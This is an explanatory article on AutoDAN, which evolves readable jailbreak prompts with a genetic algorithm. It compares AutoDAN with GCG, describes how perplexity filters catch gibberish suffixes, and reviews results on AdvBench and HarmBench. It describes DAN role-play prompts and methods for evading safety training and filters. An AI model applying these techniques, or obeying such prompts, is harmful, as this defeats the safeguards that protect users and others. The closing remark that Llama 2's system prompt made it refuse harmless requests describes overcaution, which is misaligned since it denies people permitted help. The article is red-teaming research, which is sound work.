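# AutoDAN (Liu et al.): evolving readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm

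## What AutoDAN is and the two kinds of attack it combined

AutoDAN is a method for automatically generating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a safety-trained language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It starts from a human-written jailbreak and alters it over many rounds with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, while keeping the text readable as ordinary English. Xiaogeng Liu, Nan Xu, Muhao Chen and Chaowei Xiao, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the University of Southern California and the University of California, Davis, submitted the paper on 3 October 2023 and revised it on 20 March 2024. It appeared at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

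Before *AutoDAN*, people wrote some jailbreaks by hand, which were readable but slow to produce. Programs generated others without human effort, but most were gibberish that a simple filter could catch. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted a program that generates jailbreaks that read as if a person had written them.

### Safety training and why researchers attack it

Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, a good deal of it objectionable, and they can reproduce what they learned. Developers therefore train a model further, often on human judgements of its replies, until it declines harmful requests. The result is called an "aligned" model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in the narrow sense of a model that does not generate harmful content. The extra training makes harmful replies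 less likely but does not reliably remove the model's ability to produce them, so the right input may still bring the old behaviour back.

Researchers look for such inputs on purpose, a practice known as red teaming. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *GPTFUZZER* that developers need to know how well a model resists jailbreaks before they deploy it. The same work can help attackers, and Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

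Attacks depend heavily on how much of the model the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals, or at least the probability it gives each possible next token (a token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, a word or a piece of one). An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's replies, like a customer of a commercial chatbot. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the safety training away and needs no jailbreak. White-box attacks are still useful for measurement, and a prompt made against an open model sometimes works on a closed one too, which researchers call transfer. AutoDAN is white-box in this sense because it needs token probabilities, though it does not need gradients.

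### DAN prompts: readable, but written by hand

The best-known handwritten jailbreaks are the DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which users began sharing on Reddit in 2022. A DAN prompt asks the model, in plain English, to play a character without restrictions and to answer as that character would. The same text can be reused for many requests. Yu and colleagues call such a text a template, which has a slot for the attacker's question.

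Writing templates takes skill and time, new model versions keep arriving, and a human author will overlook weaknesses that a wider search might find. Providers can also find popular templates on public forums, then block them or train the model to refuse them.

That kind of repair may be easy to get around. Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT but failed on a later one. When they added some text in front of the template, the longer prompt worked on both versions. This is only one case, but a tester with a fixed list of known jailbreaks would have recorded the later model as safe against that template.

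### GCG: automatic, but mostly gibberish

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that doesn't need a person to write the jailbreak. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a suffix, typically 20 tokens long, which a program optimises.

The program's target is the beginning of the reply. Earlier work had found that a model which starts by agreeing tends to carry on, so GCG looks for a suffix that makes an affirmative opening likely. Write $x$ for the whole input and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the desired opening. The loss, the quantity GCG tries to make small, is

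$$L(x) = -\log p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The opening restates the request as well as agreeing to it, because agreement alone is too easy to get. For example, an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke would also make the word "sure" more likely, but the model would then tell a joke instead of answering.

Finding a good suffix is hard because tokens are discrete. A model's vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of entries, so there are hundreds of thousands of ways to change one token in a 20-token suffix, and testing each one exactly requires running the model. GCG narrows down the candidates using gradients, which measure how a quantity responds to small changes in its inputs. A token can't change by a small amount, so GCG represents each position as a list of numbers, one per vocabulary entry, with 1 for the current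 token and 0 for the rest. It then computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each number, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible swap.

The forecasts can be wrong, so GCG uses them only to pick candidates. At each position it keeps the swaps with the best forecasts. It draws a random batch from these, runs the model on each candidate to get the true loss, and adopts the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this from the new suffix for hundreds of rounds.

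An older method, AutoPrompt, works much like GCG but picks one position in advance at each round, while GCG considers all of them. On Vicuna, an open model, GCG produced the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases and AutoPrompt in 25. GCG is still used as a baseline, and *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) keeps its procedure but varies where in the prompt the optimised tokens sit.

It takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues estimate that the original attack used 513,000 model evaluations, spread over two models. The bigger weakness for an attacker is that the loss doesn't reward readability. Any token that lowers $L(x)$ is acceptable, so the suffix tends to be a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and symbols.

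### Perplexity, and how a filter catches gibberish

A program can spot such a jumble without knowing what it is for. The usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty per token was the same as if four tokens had been equally likely. If every token had a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000.

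*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives examples of perplexity scores computed with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. "This film is good" scores about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the score only to about 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, more than seven times the original. Perplexity is sensitive to whether a text looks like normal writing, but it indicates very little about what the writer is asking for. The score also depends on which model computes it, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects that scores from different language models are not comparable.

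A perplexity filter computes the perplexity of each incoming prompt and rejects the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Every plain request in the collection therefore passes, and the model still has to refuse it. The filter is meant to catch the suffix that GCG adds to a request. In tests with five open models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the filter.

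Jain and colleagues also built a windowed version of the filter, which scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk's perplexity is too high, so a long stretch of good prose cannot hide a short stretch of nonsense. To simulate an attacker who knew about the filter, they added a perplexity term to GCG's loss so that it would look for suffixes that were both effective and fluent. With a weight of 0.1 on fluency, almost all the prompts passed the plain filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Heavier weights made the attack ineffective, so GCG could not achieve both fluency and effectiveness, at least with the optimisers of 2023.

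The filters also wrongly flagged some ordinary instructions, averaging about 6% for the plain version and about 9% for the windowed version across the five models. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high for a service that drops whatever it flags, and suggest using the filter to trigger further checks.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, came to a similar view from a larger sample. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and none scored below 200 after they excluded prompts that still had GCG's placeholder suffix. But some harmless prompts scored even higher, especially very short ones and those with code, mathematics or languages other than English. So they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, which caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test data.

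It caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the same test, because they were normal prose and had similar perplexities to other normal prose.

### The question, and the search method

A filter could stop the automatic attack, and a blocklist could stop known handwritten ones, but neither would be much use against an unlimited supply of new jailbreaks in plain English. Liu and colleagues ask, "Can we develop an approach that can automatically generate stealthy jailbreak prompts?" By "stealthy" they mean that the prompt makes sense as language, so a perplexity check does not detect it.

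AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, a method much older than language models. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness. Candidates with high fitness are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Crossover makes a new candidate by exchanging parts of two parents, and mutation alters a candidate at random. If the candidates are short texts, and the parents are "The train was late. We walked home." and "The bus was full. We took a taxi.", crossover might produce "The train was late. We took a taxi." Mutation might then change "late" to "slow". The algorithm scores the new candidates, discards the weak ones and repeats the process. Because it needs only a score for each finished candidate, and no gradient, it can exchange parts as large as a whole sentence. In AutoDAN, fitness is the log-probability that the target model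 begins its reply with a set affirmative phrase, which is GCG's objective with the sign reversed.

A month before Liu and colleagues, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) used a genetic algorithm to evolve jailbreak suffixes in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*. Their candidates were sequences of token numbers, initially drawn at random from the vocabulary, and a mutation replaced one token with another. They assumed black-box access, so they could not see the probability of a reply. Instead, they used a text-embedding model to turn the attacked model's reply and a target reply into vectors, and took the similarity of the two as fitness. Each run took between 50,000 and 150,000 queries, depending on the size of the population.

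It also did not improve readability. Lapid and colleagues call the resulting tokens "garbage" and expect that a perplexity check might detect them. Like GCG, a genetic algorithm that recombines random tokens has nothing steering it towards English. Readability depends more on the text the algorithm starts with and the units it exchanges than on the use of evolution. Researchers still evolve suffixes; for example, *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) pairs a genetic algorithm with suffix optimisation.

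GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues released in September 2023, is closer to AutoDAN. It adapts fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many varied inputs to find ones that break it. GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of human-written jailbreak templates. In each round it selects one, rewrites it, inserts a question and sends the result to the target model. A separate judgment model classifies the reply as a success or failure, and GPTFuzzer adds successful templates to the pool and discards the rest. This requires only black-box access, but the signal is coarser than AutoDAN's because it doesn't distinguish a template that fails narrowly from one that fails completely. AutoDAN's fitness score can rank candidates even when they all draw refusals, but only if the attacker can see the model's probabilities.

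### The other AutoDAN

In the same month as Liu and colleagues, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) from the University of Maryland and Adobe Research released a different attack, also called *AutoDAN*. Both teams wanted readable jailbreaks that pass a perplexity filter, and both took the name from the DAN prompts, but the second team's method otherwise has little in common with the genetic algorithm.

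Zhu et al.'s AutoDAN starts without a template and writes a suffix one token at a time, from left to right. For each new token, it combines two scores. The first is a gradient, as in GCG, that estimates how far a token would push the model towards the desired opening. The second is the probability the model gives that token as the next word. AutoDAN shortlists tokens by their combined score, evaluates the shortlisted tokens exactly, and samples one.

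The balance between the two scores shifts automatically with the context. Many words can follow "by" in good English, so the attack objective can determine which is chosen. After the fragment "inject", in a phrase that began with "by", almost the only readable continuation is "ing", so readability determines the choice. GCG can't shift the balance this way because it edits a sequence of fixed length, where changing an early token can make everything after it stop making sense. Zhu and colleagues report that their suffixes often end up using strategies familiar from handwritten jailbreaks, although the program was never given one. Liu et al.'s AutoDAN starts from a prompt that already uses such a strategy.

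People still confuse the two. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (Hossain, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) compares its own prompt generator with a baseline called AutoDAN, for which it cites Liu et al. But its appendix describes the baseline as a gradient-guided search for suffixes, which fits Zhu et al.'s method instead. The paper also credits Zhu et al. with AutoDAN-Turbo, a later system from Xiaogeng Liu and others. It is unclear which program produced the baseline prompts, so the paper's figures for "AutoDAN" are hard to use as evidence about either.

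## How the algorithm evolves a prompt

AutoDAN works on one request at a time. It sends the target model a jailbreak prompt together with the request, then alters only the jailbreak prompt each round until the model stops refusing or the rounds run out. Liu and colleagues describe two versions, AutoDAN-GA, which recombines only whole sentences, and AutoDAN-HGA (H for "hierarchical"), which also searches over word choice.

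### From one prompt to a population

Liu and colleagues start with one human-written prompt in the DAN style and have GPT-4 reword it repeatedly, telling it to keep the length the same. The original has already worked in some settings, so a good solution is probably close to it, and a search that starts there has much less to explore than one that starts from random tokens, as Lapid and colleagues' did. The copies must differ, because crossover between identical texts would produce nothing new and the search would settle early on a mediocre prompt. A language model can vary the words and sentence structure while keeping the meaning and the order of ideas.

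This start also helps keep the prompts readable in later steps. Every member of the population is a rewording of the same text, so the third sentence of one prompt usually serves the same purpose as the third sentence of another. The program can therefore swap them without making the passage incoherent.

Liu and colleagues don't give the population size, so anyone rerunning the method has to choose one. *CRaFT* (2026), a paper on how models represent refusal internally, uses AutoDAN as a baseline with a population of 16 and uses Mistral 7B, a small open model, to rewrite prompts during the search. Two results labelled "AutoDAN" can therefore differ in the size of the search and the quality of the rewriting model.

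### Fitness: how likely is the right opening?

The program needs a number that tells it which prompts are better. Write $J$ for the jailbreak prompt, $Q$ for the request, and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ for the tokens of a set affirmative opening, along the lines of "Sure, here is how to" followed by the request. The fitness of $J$ is

$$S(J) = \log P(r_1, \dots, r_k \mid J, Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(r_j \mid J, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1}).$$

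The score is the logarithm of a probability, so it is negative, and scores closer to zero are better. A score of -12.3 means the model would begin with exactly that opening about once in 220,000 replies.

AutoDAN scores a prompt by the first few words of the reply, even though the attacker wants the rest. A full answer can take many forms, and Liu and colleagues point out that the right one is hard to write in advance for each request. The opening is easy to specify and strongly influences what follows.

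Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured that influence. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B before any safety training, and GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the replies harmful. When they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. They also started safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Comparing models before and after safety training, they found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this to a general property of next-token prediction, which is that models tend to continue a text consistently with what came before. Safety training can therefore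 produce a refusal by changing only the first few tokens, because the model then continues the refusal.

To compute the score, the program joins the prompt, the request and the opening into one text, runs the model over it once, and records the probability of each token in the opening. The model doesn't have to generate the opening, which helps early in a search, when the model would almost never do so. AutoDAN therefore needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients, and *CRaFT* classes it as "gray-box", between white-box and black-box.

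The score is only a proxy for a successful jailbreak. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) labelled 800 replies to GCG attacks by hand. GCG optimises for the same kind of opening, and prompts with a lower loss produced fewer outright refusals. But they also produced more replies that began with the target opening and then stopped short or strayed from the request, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Forcing the model to start with the opening barely helped. The four target models included newer ones, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which often began with the set phrase and then corrected course. Llama 2, which Liu and colleagues also attacked, mostly just refused, so the proxy was probably less misleading in their tests on it.

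### Recombining sentences

Once every prompt has a score, the program chooses which ones to keep. It first copies the best few, the elite, into the next round unchanged. Liu and colleagues set the elite rate at 0.1, so with 20 prompts two survive as they are and the program has to fill 18 places. It fills them by drawing parents at random, with better prompts more likely to be drawn. The chance of drawing prompt $J_i$ is

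$$P_i = \frac{e^{S(J_i)}}{\sum_j e^{S(J_j)}},$$

a formula known as the softmax.

An example shows how strongly this favours the highest-scoring prompt. The fitness scores of -17.1, -12.3 and -15.6 come from three prompts that illustrate the method in Liu and colleagues' conference slides, but here they belong to three versions of a harmless note about a garden. The last column assumes that the program chooses only among these three.

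| Prompt | Fitness | Probability of the opening | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Keep the garden tidy. Water the plants at dawn." | -17.1 | 1 in 27 million | 0.8% |
| B: "Keep the garden neat. Water the flowers each morning." | -12.3 | 1 in 220,000 | 95.7% |
| C: "Keep the yard tidy. Give the plants a drink early." | -15.6 | 1 in 6 million | 3.5% |

Fairly small differences in score have a large effect on selection because the scores are logarithms and the softmax undoes the logarithm. The program therefore draws each prompt in proportion to how likely it makes the opening, and prompt B makes it about 120 times as likely as prompt A does. If these three prompts dominated a pool of 20, about 17 of the 18 draws would be B.

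The program then takes the parents in pairs. It crosses each pair with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise passes both on unchanged. To cross a pair, it splits each text into sentences and picks up to five breakpoints. For each stretch between breakpoints, it randomly decides which child gets which parent's version. Each sentence moves as a whole, so its grammar stays intact. If B and C cross with a breakpoint after the first sentence, the children might be "Keep the garden neat. Give the plants a drink early." and "Keep the yard tidy. Water the flowers each morning."

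Finally, each child has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewords the entire prompt as it did at the start. With 18 children per round, this happens about once every five or six rounds.

These settings do little to keep the population varied. A prompt that scores well above the rest soon fills most of the population, and crossing two copies of it changes nothing. Only the rare rewording brings in new sentences. This may be why AutoDAN-GA tends to stall, although Liu and colleagues instead say it stalls because recombining sentences ignores alternative word choices.

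### Scoring words

AutoDAN-HGA adds a search over those alternatives. It runs five rounds at the level of words for every round at the level of sentences.

The program gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, because the model responds only to whole prompts. It skips proper nouns and common words such as "the". In the garden example, "neat" appears only in B, so it gets B's fitness of -12.3. "Tidy" appears in A and C, so it gets the average of -17.1 and -15.6, which is -16.35.

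These averages can jump about from round to round, so the program blends each one with the word's previous score:

$$\text{new score} = \frac{\text{previous score} + \text{current average}}{2}.$$

The program averages each word's new score with its score from the last round, which Liu and colleagues call momentum. If "neat" had a score of -14.3 after the last round and gets -12.3 in this one, its updated score is -13.3. If "tidy" had a score of -15.65, it moves to -16.0. The program then ranks all the words, keeps a fixed number of the top-ranked ones, and uses them to replace near-synonyms in the population's prompts. Because "neat" outranks "tidy", prompt A could become "Keep the garden neat. Water the plants at dawn."

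This way of assigning credit is crude. "Neat", "flowers" and "morning" all get -12.3 because they appear only in B, and the calculation doesn't show which of them helped, or whether the sentence structure did. A larger population separates the words better because each word appears with a wider variety of other words.

The replacement rule as printed is also odd, because it favours the worse words on its list. When several of them could replace the same word, the chance of accepting each is its score divided by the sum of their scores. The scores are log-probabilities, which are negative, so a worse word gets a larger share of the sum. If "neat" scores -13.3 and "tidy" scores -16.0, the formula gives "neat", the better word, a 45% chance and "tidy" a 55% chance. Unless the program rescales the scores first, only the cutoff for making the list favours good words.

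The sentence-level rounds copy the best prompts unchanged into the next generation, so the best score cannot fall. The word-level rounds, as published, update every prompt, including the best ones, and a word swap that reads well may still lower a prompt's fitness.

### When the search stops

The program also checks the target model's replies against a list of typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It stops when it finds none, or after 100 rounds, and returns the prompt with the highest fitness at that point. The fitness score guides the search, but this much simpler check usually determines when it ends. The check closely resembles the keyword rate, one of Liu and colleagues' two measures of success, so the search stops as soon as it has a prompt that is likely to count as a success.

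*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He et al., 2024) shows how much early stopping can matter. Lin, He and colleagues ran AutoDAN on 100 requests per model, once stopping at the first success and once letting it run to the end. Their stopping test was stricter, since a trained classifier had to confirm that the reply answered the request. The same classifier judged the final results. With early stopping, AutoDAN succeeded on all 100 requests against Vicuna, 54 against Gemma 7B and 11 against Llama 2 7B. Without it, the counts fell to 87, 20 and 0. GCG's counts fell less on these three models, but on Llama 3 its count dropped from 60 to 10. Continuing to optimise the opening evidently did not preserve the prompts that worked. Much of the benefit of a long search seems to come from trying many candidates and stopping at one that succeeds.

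### Which parts do the work

Liu and colleagues tested the components on Llama 2 7B, the most resistant of their three open models, by adding them one at a time. They measured the keyword rate, the share of 520 requests that drew a reply with no refusal phrase. The human-written DAN prompt alone scored 2.3%. The basic genetic algorithm reached 27.3% without DAN, starting from a prompt of similar length that told the model to act as an assistant that responds to every query.

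Starting from the DAN prompt raised the rate to 41.5%, adding language-model mutation raised it to 56.2%, and adding the hierarchy raised it to 60.8%. Liu and colleagues added the parts in only one order, so the gain from each may depend on which others were already present.

The third step needs a closer look because mutation is so rare. With a population of 20, a full run of 100 sentence-level rounds would include about 18 rewordings. If the limit of 100 also counts word-level rounds, AutoDAN-HGA would make only about three. Most successful runs stop early and have even fewer. So few rewordings probably wouldn't add nearly 15 percentage points by themselves, but the same language-model routine is also applied to every prompt when creating the starting population.

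A smaller test supports the idea that the start matters most. Using AutoDAN-GA and 100 requests, Liu and colleagues compared starting prompts reworded by a language model with ones in which a program had replaced about 10% of the words with dictionary synonyms. The keyword rate was 51% with the language model and 33% with the synonyms, a gap larger than the whole third step in the main test. It's unclear whether the swap affected only the starting prompts or mutation as well, because Liu and colleagues describe the test as one of initialisation in the text but label the results as a comparison of mutation schemes. Still, AutoDAN most likely owes much of its success to starting with a good range of well-written prompts.

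### Does the hierarchy help?

Liu and colleagues first support searching at two levels with a graph of the loss, which is the fitness with its sign reversed, during a search. AutoDAN-HGA's loss keeps falling, while AutoDAN-GA's levels off, and they conclude that AutoDAN-GA is stuck at a local minimum, a point where no small change lowers the loss. The success rates are less clear-cut. The table gives the keyword rate, the Recheck rate (the share of replies that GPT-4 judged to answer the request) and the perplexity of the prompts.

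| Target model | Version | Keyword rate | Recheck rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AutoDAN-GA | 56.2% | 58.5% | 40.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | AutoDAN-HGA | 60.8% | 65.6% | 54.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoDAN-GA | 97.3% | 95.0% | 37.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7% | 91.7% | 46.5 |
| Guanaco 7B | AutoDAN-GA | 98.3% | 94.6% | 38.8 |
| Guanaco 7B | AutoDAN-HGA | 98.5% | 93.7% | 39.3 |

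On Llama 2, the hierarchy improves both measures. The keyword rate rises by 24 requests out of 520, which could be chance, but the Recheck rate rises by 37, which is less likely to be. Vicuna and Guanaco almost never give a refusal phrase with either version, so the hierarchy has little room to improve the keyword rate, and it lowers the Recheck rate. The drop is trivial on Guanaco but 17 requests on Vicuna. This may be because the fitness score rewards the opening of a response, and a search that gets better at producing that opening doesn't necessarily get better answers. The word-level search also makes the prompts slightly less natural, because it swaps synonyms without checking how they fit the sentence, and perplexity rises on all three models.

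The hierarchy helped most when Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo with prompts evolved against open models. With prompts evolved on Vicuna, the keyword rate was 59.0% for AutoDAN-GA and 70.8% for AutoDAN-HGA. With prompts evolved on Llama 2, the rates were closer, at 61.9% and 65.8%.

The loss graph is weaker evidence than these figures. When Lin and colleagues plotted randomly chosen AutoDAN searches against Gemma 7B, the loss fluctuated much more than GCG's did, and they concluded that AutoDAN's success "heavily relies on the random search" rather than on lowering the loss. They also replaced the affirmative opening with an objective that pushed the model's internal representation of a prompt towards those of harmless prompts. On Llama 2 7B, this raised GCG's success rate from 41.0% to 69.4%, but AutoDAN's only from 13.1% to 15.0%, even though the new version of AutoDAN ran for 300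 rounds instead of 100. On Gemma, AutoDAN's rate fell from 59.8% to 46.2%. If the choice of objective makes so little difference to AutoDAN on Llama 2, a steadily falling loss is weak evidence that the hierarchy produces more working jailbreaks.

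## How often it worked, compared with GCG

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. Its 520 requests cover subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation, discrimination and threats, and many of them are nearly the same. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark of attacks, reports only 58 distinct behaviours among them.

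Liu and colleagues tested each AutoDAN prompt on the same request and model used to evolve it. Two of the three open models, Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B, are fine-tuned versions of Meta's first Llama model. The third, Llama 2 7B Chat, is Meta's own chat model and had been through several rounds of manual red teaming. They ran Llama 2 without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. They ran GCG for up to 1,000 steps per request, with the same early-stopping rule as AutoDAN.

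### Two ways to count a success

The refusal phrases used to compute the keyword rate include words such as "illegal" and "unethical" as well as apologies. A full answer that ends with "However, this is illegal" therefore counts as a refusal. Nonsense also counts as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of the listed phrases. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, makes the same criticism of refusal checks in general and recommends them only as a supplementary measure.

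Liu and colleagues compared the keyword check and the GPT-4 verdicts used for the Recheck rate with human judgement on 50 of Llama 2's replies to GCG prompts. Five people judged each reply, and the majority decided. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 90% of the replies, and the keyword check agreed on 76%.

The keyword check and the human reviewers each counted seven successes in 50 replies, a rate of 14%. But their results differed on 12 replies, so only one of the keyword check's seven successes was also a success according to the reviewers. Recheck, with GPT-4 as the judge, counted 12 successes and differed from the reviewers on five replies, so it must have found all seven of theirs and added five more. Recheck is clearly the better measure of the two, but it overcounted. Its results also depend heavily on which model is the judge. The five language models that Liu and colleagues tried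 gave success rates from 22% to 74% for the same replies.

All 50 replies came from GCG, so the check doesn't show how well either measure handles a model that answers in the voice of a DAN character. The result may also depend on what the judge reads besides the reply. Mazeika and colleagues describe Recheck as reading the jailbreak prompt and the reply, but not the plain request. *SoK* reports that the HarmBench classifier judged the same saved replies to another attack twice, once with the original request and once with the jailbreak prompt, and the success rates differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.

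### The original results

| Target model | Attack | Keyword rate | Recheck rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7% | 91.7% |
| Guanaco 7B | GCG | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Guanaco 7B | AutoDAN-HGA | 98.5% | 93.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | GCG | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | AutoDAN-HGA | 60.8% | 65.6% |

Measured by keyword matching, AutoDAN-HGA succeeded on 85 more requests than GCG across the three models, and 80 of those were on Llama 2. Both attacks succeeded nearly every time on Vicuna and Guanaco. These two models were already weak targets, since the handwritten DAN prompt alone succeeded about 35% of the time on each by the same measure.

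AutoDAN's lead on Llama 2 is larger under Recheck, at 117 requests. AutoDAN also leads by 22 requests on Vicuna, but GCG leads by 20 on Guanaco. So the claim that AutoDAN is the stronger attack, and not just the more readable one, depends mostly on Llama 2, the model on which later test results differ most from the paper's.

AutoDAN was also faster, averaging 715 seconds per prompt on one A100 GPU, compared with 922 for GCG. For all 520 requests, that comes to about 103 hours, compared with 133. Both attacks stop when they succeed, so AutoDAN was probably faster partly because it succeeded more often.

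It's not entirely clear whether these times include the calls to GPT-4. Liu and colleagues note that the speed of mutation depends on how fast the language model responds, and they use the times to argue that mutation by GPT-4 doesn't slow the search down. That argument makes sense only if the times include the mutation calls. They don't say whether the times also include GPT-4 writing the starting population, which a user could prepare once and reuse for every request. The times don't reflect what OpenAI charges for the calls, an expense GCG doesn't have.

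### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because earlier work had tested attacks using at least nine different set-ups, so the results couldn't be compared. Changing the number of tokens a model could write changed success rates measured by phrase matching by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences.

They also wrote new requests, 400 of them in text form. Of these, 200 are short, self-contained requests modelled on collections such as AdvBench, 100 come with supporting context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. For the copyright requests, a program checks whether the reply contains the protected text. For the rest, Mazeika and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 13B that they had trained on GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the AdvBench keyword check. A reply counts as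 a success if it is a clear attempt to fulfil the request, even if it includes a warning or mistakes.

Mazeika and colleagues ran both attacks on 19 open models, where AutoDAN's average success rate was 52.3% and GCG's was 54.3%. Including two large models that they didn't attack with GCG raises AutoDAN's average to 52.7%. GCG's small lead comes from the three Llama 2 models. On the other 16, AutoDAN averaged about 62% and GCG about 58%.

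The table gives success rates for six of the models on the 200 short requests, which are the most similar to AdvBench. The handwritten jailbreaks are a fixed set of templates similar to DAN, taken from the internet.

| Target model | Plain request | Handwritten jailbreaks | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 79.5% | 62.5% |
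| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 51.9% | 56.0% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 71.1% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 83.4% | 90.5% | 97.5% |

AutoDAN did best on models that often complied with plain requests. Its highest success rate across all 400 requests was 75.0%, on Zephyr, whose developers had not trained it to avoid harmful output. Plain requests already succeeded on Zephyr about 65% of the time. The results on Vicuna and Orca 2 are better evidence that evolving the prompt helps, because AutoDAN succeeded far more often on those models than handwritten jailbreaks did.

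On Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN did no better than plain requests. It succeeded on 0.5% of all 400 requests, compared with 0.8% for plain requests and 32.5% for GCG.

### Why did AutoDAN fail on Llama 2?

In the final version of their paper, Liu and colleagues concede that the genetic algorithm does poorly on Llama 2 "with robust system prompts". They compare this to the vanishing-gradient problem, in which the signal that guides training becomes too weak to be useful. They add that AutoDAN still does well on most models, citing HarmBench and EasyJailbreak. HarmBench supports this claim, as AutoDAN's success rate was above 50% on 15 of the 21 open models.

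In *EasyJailbreak*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that AutoDAN succeeded more often than GCG on Llama 2. They reimplemented 11 attacks in one software framework, tested them on AdvBench requests with the settings from each attack's paper, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the replies. AutoDAN succeeded on 51% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 72% against the 13B version, compared with 46% for GCG on both. AutoDAN reached at least 89% on each of the other six open models.

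GCG's success rates look oddly low on some of those six models, at 10% on InternLM 7B and 48% on Qwen 7B. This may be partly because EasyJailbreak's version of GCG checks whether a reply begins with exactly the target text, while its version of AutoDAN only checks that the reply contains no refusal phrases. So the results are better evidence that AutoDAN can work on Llama 2 than that it beats GCG.

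HarmBench differed from the original test in several ways, and most of them seem too small to explain a fall from around 60% to 0.5%:

- **The requests.** AutoDAN also scored 0.5% on the 200 short requests, which resemble AdvBench's.
- **The judge.** HarmBench's classifier does miss some successes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), it missed 16 of the 26 replies from Llama 3 that human labels counted as successes for GCG. But a judge that missed as many of AutoDAN's would still have left it with more than 20%, and the same classifier gave GCG 32.5%.
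- **The rewriting model.** Mazeika and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open model, to save money, and they acknowledge that this can weaken an attack. It didn't stop AutoDAN from reaching 89.5% on Vicuna. Even with dictionary synonyms in place of GPT-4's rewording, AutoDAN kept a keyword rate of 33% on Llama 2, and Mixtral should rewrite better than a dictionary.

The system prompt is the best remaining candidate. Meta's default prompt for Llama 2 told the model to avoid harmful content. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding this prompt greatly reduced the HarmBench success rate of a different jailbreak, which edits the model's weights, on Llama 2 models. The same prompt made no significant difference to Qwen models, so Llama 2 seems to have been unusually responsive to it. According to *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost)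 anything* (2024), Meta later withdrew the prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

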